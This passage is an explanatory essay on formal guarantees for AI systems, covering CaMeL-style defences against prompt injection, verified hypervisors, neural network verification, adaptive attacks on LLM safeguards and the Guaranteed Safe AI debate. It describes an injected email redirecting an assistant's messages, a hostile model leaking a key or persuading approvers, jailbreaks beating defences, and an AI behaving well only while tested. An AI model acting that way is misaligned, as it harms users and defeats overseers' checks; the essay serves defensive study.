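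- Text from the payroll folder never goes to anyone outside the company.
- The assistant asks the security team for approval before it disconnects a computer from the network.
- The assistant sends at most 20 messages a day.

Whether an assistant obeys the rule "the message must not mislead its reader" depends on what the reader believes and what is true. The same goes for "the summary must be accurate" and "the new code must be harmless". Engineers can replace such a rule with one they can define, such as a ban on attachments, but the proof only shows that the assistant sends no attachments.

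### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find Bob's address in my inbox and tell him the meeting is at 3pm." In one email in the inbox, an attacker tells the assistant to forward every message to the attacker's address.

In the simplest design, one model reads both the user's request and the emails, and can use every tool. The request and the emails both reach the model as text, so it may follow an attacker's instruction in an email as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

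One defence is a learned filter, a second model trained to recognise and block such instructions. It is easy to add and does not restrict the assistant's tasks. But nobody can list in advance the wordings it will miss, and an attacker can keep rewording the email until a version gets through.

An ordinary sandbox doesn't help much either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits SMTP, the standard protocol for sending email, an injected prompt can still leak sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The sandbox can observe only that a permitted program is using a permitted connection.

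CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the request about Bob, the steps would be:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python: read the inbox, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
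2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan. Only the interpreter can use tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the emails to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they are attached to data, whereas seL4's capabilities give rights to programs.
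5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. One policy might forbid sending a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

The instruction to forward the inbox now has no effect, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But the attacker's email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this substitution, but the policy blocks the message because the address is labeled as coming from an untrusted email.

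For this to work, a value must not lose its label when the plan processes it. Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted, and give any computed value the rank of its least trusted input. If prov(x) is the rank of x, and higher ranks mean less trust, then

prov(f(x, y)) = max(prov(x), prov(y))

A sentence that combines the user's words with a line from an email counts as untrusted. Coproduct's *Verified Claims* lists a Lean proof of a similar rule for an open-source security project, under which combining data never makes its label less restrictive.

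The policy also blocks the honest request, because Bob's real address came from an email too and the interpreter can't distinguish it from the attacker's. To avoid this, the user could type the address, or the plan could look it up in an address book that outsiders can't edit. The design can't handle requests such as "Do whatever my manager's latest email asks," because the privileged model can't write the plan when only the email specifies the actions.

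### What CaMeL's guarantee depends on

CaMeL has no machine-checked proof like seL4's. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, its designers listed the lack of formality as a limitation. The trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies and the labels that developers assign to each tool's output. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult because the plans inherit Python features such as reflection, which lets a program inspect and alter itself.

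CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and its data rules rely on an honest planning model. In CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, any text written directly into the plan counts as trusted. A hostile planning model could therefore write an attacker's address into the plan, and a rule that allows only trusted recipients would accept it.

The design is therefore much stronger against hostile emails than against a hostile model. Treating the model as the hostile partition would require a stricter policy, such as one that checks each recipient against a list the model can't change.

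### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a plan can run many steps before the interpreter blocks one. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every point the plan can reach and every step between them. The model checker nuXmv then determines whether any path through the diagram breaks a rule.

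Nikolaou and colleagues demonstrate this with a plan like the one for Bob, but for a chat service. The plan becomes five states in a row: start, read the messages, extract the address, send the message, finish. In their notation, AG means "always, on every path", and the rule is:

AG(send message ⇒ recipient trusted)

The recipient is untrusted in the plan's fourth state, so the plan breaks the rule. The model checker returns the path to that state, and CaMeLoT uses it to tell the planning model what to repair. This happens before any tool runs, so there are no actions to undo.

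A loop could repeat any number of times, which would make the diagram infinite. CaMeLoT instead lets the loop continue or stop after each pass. The diagram then includes every path the real plan could take, but also some it never could, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Checking the whole plan also makes new kinds of rules possible. If AF means "eventually, on every path", the rule that every security ticket must eventually be resolved or passed on is:

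AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ticket or escalate it))

CaMeL's own policies can't naturally express this, because they apply to one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an assistant that handles security alerts and, for each rule, an unsafe plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test doesn't measure how often either system would stop a real attack.

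The formula for one of the seven rules is weaker than the rule's description. The rule is supposed to require human approval before the assistant takes a strong action, such as disconnecting a computer, but the formula requires only that the plan has *requested* approval. The assistant could therefore request approval and act without waiting for an answer, unless the approval tool itself stops the plan when a person refuses.

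A plan that does nothing would satisfy any rule that only forbids actions, much as a compiler that refused every program would satisfy CompCert's theorem. So CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request, for example that the plan must eventually send the message. A language model proposes each requirement by filling in one of ten fixed forms, and ordinary code checks the result and translates it into logic. The fixed forms prevent the model from writing arbitrary formulas, but it can still misread the request.

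### The cost in usefulness

Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. None of the tasks included an attack. The planning model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both completed the task | 42 |
| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
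| Both allowed a plan that failed to do the task | 22 |

CaMeL thus completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51, or about half. The 22 failures came from poor plans, and a stronger model would probably reduce them. The 17 blocked tasks resulted more directly from the policies, which stopped them even though nobody was attacking. CaMeLoT's repair step was off except for unsupported code, so a planner that could revise rejected plans might have completed some of the blocked tasks.

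The share of tasks blocked varied a lot with the type of work. Both systems blocked 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks. The test had no undefended assistant for comparison, so it can't show how many tasks failed overall because of the defences. It also included no attacks, so it didn't measure how much security they added.

CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The other six depend on facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT therefore keeps CaMeL's checks and adds its own.

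### Harm through permitted channels

Even a perfectly enforced boundary lets through whatever its rules permit. The designers of the HACMS aircraft accepted this limit and treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate. The problem is worse for an AI assistant, because the program choosing among the permitted actions may itself be untrusted.

For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email and send the summary to a colleague, whose address the user provides. The plan is sound and the recipient is trusted. But if an attacker wrote the email, it can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the interpreter will send it if the policy allows untrusted text in the body. A policy that forbids untrusted text there would prevent the assistant from sending any email summaries.

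A hostile model has more options. It could add a subtle flaw to a program it is allowed to edit. If the rules require a person's approval, it could write a persuasive argument for approving. That person is then part of the boundary, and no one can prove that a person will resist persuasion.

Engineers can respond by narrowing the permissions. Suppose a hostile model has access to a 256-bit encryption key and wants to leak it to someone it writes to. If it can write free text, one short message is enough. If it can only choose among four standard replies, each message carries at most

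log₂ 4 = 2 bits

and leaking the key takes at least 128 messages. With a limit of 20 messages a day, that is at least seven days, during which someone might notice. The model could also pass information through the timing of its messages, so the boundary would have to fix when they go out as well. Four sentences that people wrote in advance also leave a model little room to persuade anyone.

This reply is convincing for leaks, where harm grows with the amount of information that gets out. It is weaker when a single choice can do harm. A model that can only approve or reject payments outputs one bit per decision, but it can still approve a fraudulent payment. Narrowing the output also makes the assistant less useful, since four standard replies won't cover a customer's unusual question.

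Engineers can reduce this conflict by splitting the work, as Boeing's engineers split the helicopter's software. A component that reads untrusted email doesn't need the right to pay invoices. But any component that does valuable work needs some permission it could misuse, and a proof about the boundary can only show how large that permission is.

### Verified boundaries in production

Amazon now uses a verified boundary in its commercial cloud, where different customers' virtual machines share the same computers. The Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust, keeps these virtual machines apart. It sits beneath the rest of Amazon's hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*).

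In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi says that the rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine's interface and can't reach customers' data directly. Amazon has therefore put most of its hypervisor on the untrusted side of the boundary, where HACMS put Linux. The engine is available on all of Amazon's servers with Graviton5 processors.

Amazon's team used Isabelle/HOL, as the seL4 team did, and proved similar properties:

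- Each verified operation does what its specification requires. It also finishes, stays within its memory and causes no runtime errors.
- An observer can't learn a virtual machine's private state, apart from information that the machine is permitted to release.
- Operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of another.

Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. The total had grown to about 330,000 when Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a conference in 2026. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could recheck a version of about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

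Chong and colleagues describe narrower coverage than Mulligan, who announced that the engine behaves as specified for all operations. The proofs cover power management, the core operations for managing virtual machines, and part of the handling of memory and instruction faults. They don't yet cover management of the virtual interrupt controller or of PCI devices, such as network cards and graphics processors. As with seL4, the gap for devices matters because many of them can write directly to memory. Saidi adds that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

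A company could run an AI agent's tools in one of these virtual machines. The proofs would then help protect other customers on the same computer, but they wouldn't stop the agent from misusing a network connection or password that the company had given it.

Isolation also has drawbacks in operation, whether or not it comes with a proof. In November 2026, Amazon launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give each workload its own small virtual machine and kernel. According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), workloads can't use a GPU directly, each virtual processor can host at most five sandboxes, and customers get half the computing power on some types of server. The GPU restriction matters less for an agent's tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, than for the model itself.

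Microsoft applies proofs to a smaller piece of software, the code that first reads an incoming message. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft researchers, takes a description of a message format and generates a parser in C. The proofs show that the parser stays within its memory and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. Microsoft uses these parsers in the networking code of Hyper-V, its hypervisor.

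lean-zip's crashes began in an unproved parser, so this is a sensible place to put a proof. For an email assistant, such a parser could rule out attacks that use malformed messages to take over the program. It would do nothing against prompt injection, because the attacker's email can be a perfectly well-formed message.

### AI-written proofs about existing code

The leaders of HACMS advised against trying to verify existing code. Amazon's engineers took a similar view, designing the Nitro Isolation Engine for verification from the start and writing it in a restricted subset of Rust. But the software around an AI model includes many old libraries whose developers did not plan for verification. In 2026, AI systems began producing proofs about such code on a large scale.

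In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs, produced with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes.

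According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical program has 18,000 processor instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

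These proofs establish much less than functional correctness, because a library that returned the wrong answer without failing an assertion would still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that they cover 239 specific entry points in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, with a different version of the standard C library.

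*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards closing that gap. Two security companies began the project in mid-September 2026 and within seven weeks published a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from start to exit. Because the proof is about the finished machine code, it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct.

x86 makes this much harder than RISC-V. The standard function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simple RISC-V library, but 316 in the version that the x86 program used, with 45 jumps between them. The proof also has many conditions. The program must run as a single thread on one particular type of processor, and the operating system must never refuse it memory. The theorem even allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its own code.

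In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proving that software doesn't crash. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes AI agents that proved security properties of the library behind the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs connect the design of Signal's protocol to the unmodified machine code. Wi-Fi encryption lacked that connection when the KRACK attack broke it.

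The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To rely on the result, people have to trust or review about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, more than twice the length of seL4's C code.

CPython, the program that runs most Python code, is harder to verify because Python has no precise written definition. For *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the translations. The agents wrote 613,318 lines, and by November a second set of agents had reviewed and accepted 4,071 functions, or 16 percent of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

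In the first attempt, however, fewer than half of the functions that reviewers checked passed. The proofs were valid but often useless. One proof showed that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which would also be true of a function that always crashed. The reviewing agents now reject any theorem that a broken version of the function could also satisfy.

Andrews and Zhang's theorems are also about the Lean copies, not CPython. The agents compare each copy with the real function on at least 50,000 inputs, but no refinement proof like seL4's connects the two. In one case, memory requests could never fail in the copy of a function that writes JSON, so the agents proved a theorem that was true of the copy but false of real Python.

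Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing accurate models. They work for a company that sells expertise in this work, but the CPython project supports their argument. In that project, the agents could produce thousands of theorems, and most of the difficulty was making them meaningful.

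The boundary around an AI agent is a promising target for this work because its rules can be short even if the code that enforces them is long. CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's project also generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, and applied the verification tool Verus to it. To support CaMeL's guarantee, engineers would need to prove that such an interpreter never loses a label and never runs a tool without checking the policy. The proof would cover every plan and email, but the policy could still contain a mistake like the one in CaMeLoT's approval rule.

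## Whether guarantees can cover the model itself

Engineers can prove things about an interpreter or a kernel because they can write down what it should do. A neural network is in one sense simpler than either, because its code multiplies, adds and applies a few fixed functions. Engineers could prove that it does this arithmetic correctly, but that would establish very little about how a model answers questions. The answers depend on the model's parameters, which in a large language model are billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically.

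A specification for a language model would have to define "harmless" for every possible text, and no accepted definition exists. A list of household chemicals that are dangerous to mix can protect one reader and help another to hurt someone, and a rule about the text alone can't separate the two cases.

Formal guarantees can cover some learned models. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the situation, so its designers could write ten precise rules about its advice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 tested combinations of network and rule, proving that the rule held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47.

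### Proving that small changes make no difference

For images and text, researchers usually settle for a more modest property called local robustness. If f(x) is the class that a network assigns to an input x, the network is locally robust at x if no change smaller than ε alters the answer:

if ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

The size of a change, ‖x′ − x‖, can mean the largest change to any single number in the input. It can also mean ordinary distance, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

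This property doesn't depend on a definition of what a cat looks like, because it only requires the classifier's answer to stay the same. A classifier can therefore satisfy it while giving a wrong answer. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region around a manipulated input in which the classifier provably gives the attacker's chosen answer.

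A verifier proves local robustness by calculating how much each value inside the network can vary. For example, a tiny network might take one input x between −1 and 1 and output the sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two values lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives 2, which is too loose to prove this. The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0. On each side, one of the two values is always 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

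Verifying a network with n such functions could require checking up to 2^n cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers use graphics processors to calculate tighter bounds, and split the problem when those bounds are not enough.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove robustness without analysing the inside of the network. They turn any classifier f into a new one that makes many copies of the input x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability that f returns the winning class, A, on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up, B.

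Suppose an attacker shifts x by δ. The shift makes points ahead of x, in the direction of δ, more likely to appear among the noisy copies, and points behind x less likely. Class A therefore loses the most votes if f returns A at exactly the points furthest behind, up to some cut-off. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the points behind the cut-off to have total probability pA, the cut-off must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. The shift moves x closer to the cut-off by ‖δ‖, so even in this worst case

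P(A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Class B gains the most votes if f returns B at exactly the points furthest ahead. The same calculation gives

P(B) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Class A still wins if the first bound is greater than the second. Φ always increases, so it is enough to compare what is inside the brackets:

Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ

Solving for ‖δ‖ shows that the answer can't change as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

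R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up this distance by changing one value by 0.64. The attacker could also use it up by changing every value in an image with 150,528 values by about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

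Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it from samples, with a small chance of error. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as A, then pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.2. Testing a hundred times as many copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

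On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5. The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers. But as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out, the standard version certifies only a ball measured by the L2 norm. Other researchers have extended it to regions of different shapes, and some have found limits to the approach.

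### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs neural network verifiers on shared problems and on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition grew to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all of them. This set of problems dates from 2022, so the largest network is not new.

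A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, and this design involves more kinds of mathematical function than VGG16's. The two in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had removed layers and made other simplifications so that verification would be feasible. With changes limited to one brightness step, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers counted ten of its other results as incorrect. The designers had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the set can't be used to check whether a tool wrongly declares a network robust.

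Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, at a cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for several such networks, including these three:

| Image collection | Largest change to each value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

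Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90 percent of the images in CIFAR-10. A developer would have to give up a lot of that accuracy to get a guarantee against changes that most people would barely notice.

The verifiers are improving quickly, partly because AI now helps to write them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude to write a verifier called vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition's main track, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 problems against the winner's 3,164. None of its results were counted as incorrect, while eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one that was. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as proof assistants do.

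### Errors from rounding

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts before it adds, the answer is 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different hardware may add them in a different order and get a different result.

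Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to attack neural network verifiers. They searched efficiently for inputs to a trained network that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. They also built networks that made a second type of verifier give wrong results. The verifiers' mistake resembles the one in Bentley's binary search proof.

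*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that existing verifiers still check the wrong network, because they prove bounds for the full-precision version rather than the deployed one. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether a verifier is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the rules exactly and ran every counterexample on the same reference software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on which software runs the network.

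### Small changes are a poor model of misuse

Someone misusing a language model can write any text they like, not just a slightly altered version of a harmless request. The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

The competition's language problems, called safeNLP, show how far verification is from handling this. One group concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated misspellings, word changes and paraphrases. A language model called Sentence-BERT turned each version into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gave the right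 answer everywhere in the box.

The best tools verified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample might not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in a box come from no text. A proof may not cover a paraphrase that nobody generated, because the paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not Sentence-BERT.

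### How defences without proofs hold up

Most safeguards for language models are learned, and developers usually test them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some defences targeted jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content, and others targeted prompt injection. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and checked the successes by hand.

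| Kind of defence | Name | Highest automated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
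| A separate filter model | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test of the model's behaviour | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| A hidden test of the model's behaviour | MELON | 95% |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2 percent of a fixed set of attacks. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

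The attackers had generous computing budgets and, against the filters, could see each filter's confidence scores. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The tests also differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences limited the assistant's actions from outside.

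Some learned safeguards last much longer under attack. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week. Four people got past all eight stages of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

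The safeguard withstood three thousand hours of red-teaming, which is a strong result and makes it useful against people who would give up sooner. Unlike the tests of seL4 and CompCert, though, this red-teaming came with no proof ruling out any class of attack, so a later attack of any kind could still succeed.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to replace this kind of evidence with proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that an AI system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes, and that a malicious user cannot make it do so. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program obeys certain rules.

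Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Requiring proofs could stop the plan at several points. The AI system would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, develop the idea into a general framework with three components:

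- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It has to represent ordinary probabilities and also "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody knows what the probabilities are.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

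One way to write such a guarantee is to let W be the set of world models that people consider possible and p the highest acceptable risk:

for every world model M in W, P_M(harm) ≤ p

A guarantee can allow some risk. For a DNA synthesiser, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

This approach doesn't always require a proof about the network's parameters. An untrusted model could propose a plan or design with a proof that it is safe, and a small trusted program could check the proof. CompCert treats its register allocator similarly.

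Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only until it ends. A proof that covered every input would rule out both problems. They add that rival companies or countries could check a proof without having to trust each other much.

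### Modelling biology and people

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantive critics in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to programs and mathematical models, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in its landing computer, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

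Predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful would be far harder. Dickson points to a 2022 simulation of one very simple cell, which covered 20 minutes of the cell's life and was near the limit of what researchers could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated, and a virus can take years to do its damage. The model would also need data about the body. Google researchers' map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

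In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He adds that nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does.

People may be harder to model than cells. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, a verifier would need to know who will read it and how they will react. If the verifier used a model that allowed for every possible reaction, it would reject nearly every answer, because somebody could react badly to almost any sentence. One commenter on Ammann's post therefore asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that includes every real reaction and is still useful.

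Dickson also doubts that a proof about a machine would be as easy to check as a proof in mathematics. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would need to know that its circuits match the proof and contain no hidden changes, which could require taking it apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the machine it runs on. The HACMS helicopter's processor raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

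### What the advocates reply

Some replies narrow the claim. Martinez Suñe points out that the framework does not promise a failure rate of zero, which answers the charge that its advocates demand certainty. But this point doesn't supply a trustworthy world model, and a calculated risk of one in a million means little if the model omits the way the harm happens.

Omohundro replies that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible, as the seL4 team did. He also argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has tested approximations of them. Other researchers answer that these approximations work only in particular situations and often depend on measurements. Engineers allow for this with safety margins, which work well for a bridge but are less reliable against an intelligent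 attacker who looks for a situation where the approximation fails.

He expected AI systems to make proofs much easier to produce, and they have. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs and doubted it would help as much with models and specifications. The AI-written proofs about software fit both views, because agents found proofs easier to produce than meaningful theorems.

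The two sides come closest to agreeing on computer infrastructure. Omohundro describes his aim as protecting software, cryptography and hardware from attack by AI systems, not proving that a system like the human brain will always behave safely. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. A commenter on the same post by Ammann finds most of the plan premature but would keep this part. Even with verified infrastructure, an AI system could do harm by persuading people or by using unverified equipment.

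I think it is consistent to monitor a system that comes with a guarantee, though another critic sees a contradiction. Engineers would use monitoring to find out if the world model behind the guarantee had stopped matching the world.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper, initially led it. Under the original plan, the programme would build a language and software tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Separate teams would develop AI that could use them.

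In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition to choose a team for the AI work, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities it had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. It put more effort into the tools instead.

Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple. According to ARIA, the programme is shifting towards practical applications and will probably start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Kathleen Fisher, who earlier managed HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive.

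By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight new projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that software and hardware already in use are correct. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA reviews further proposals every quarter but expects to fund only a few.

The change of direction fits the critics' view that proofs work best on software and hardware. ARIA did not concede the critics' other points, since it attributed the cancellation of the AI work to faster progress in AI, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the new projects mostly concern systems that engineers can specify, so even if they all succeed, they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can build a reliable world model of biology or people.
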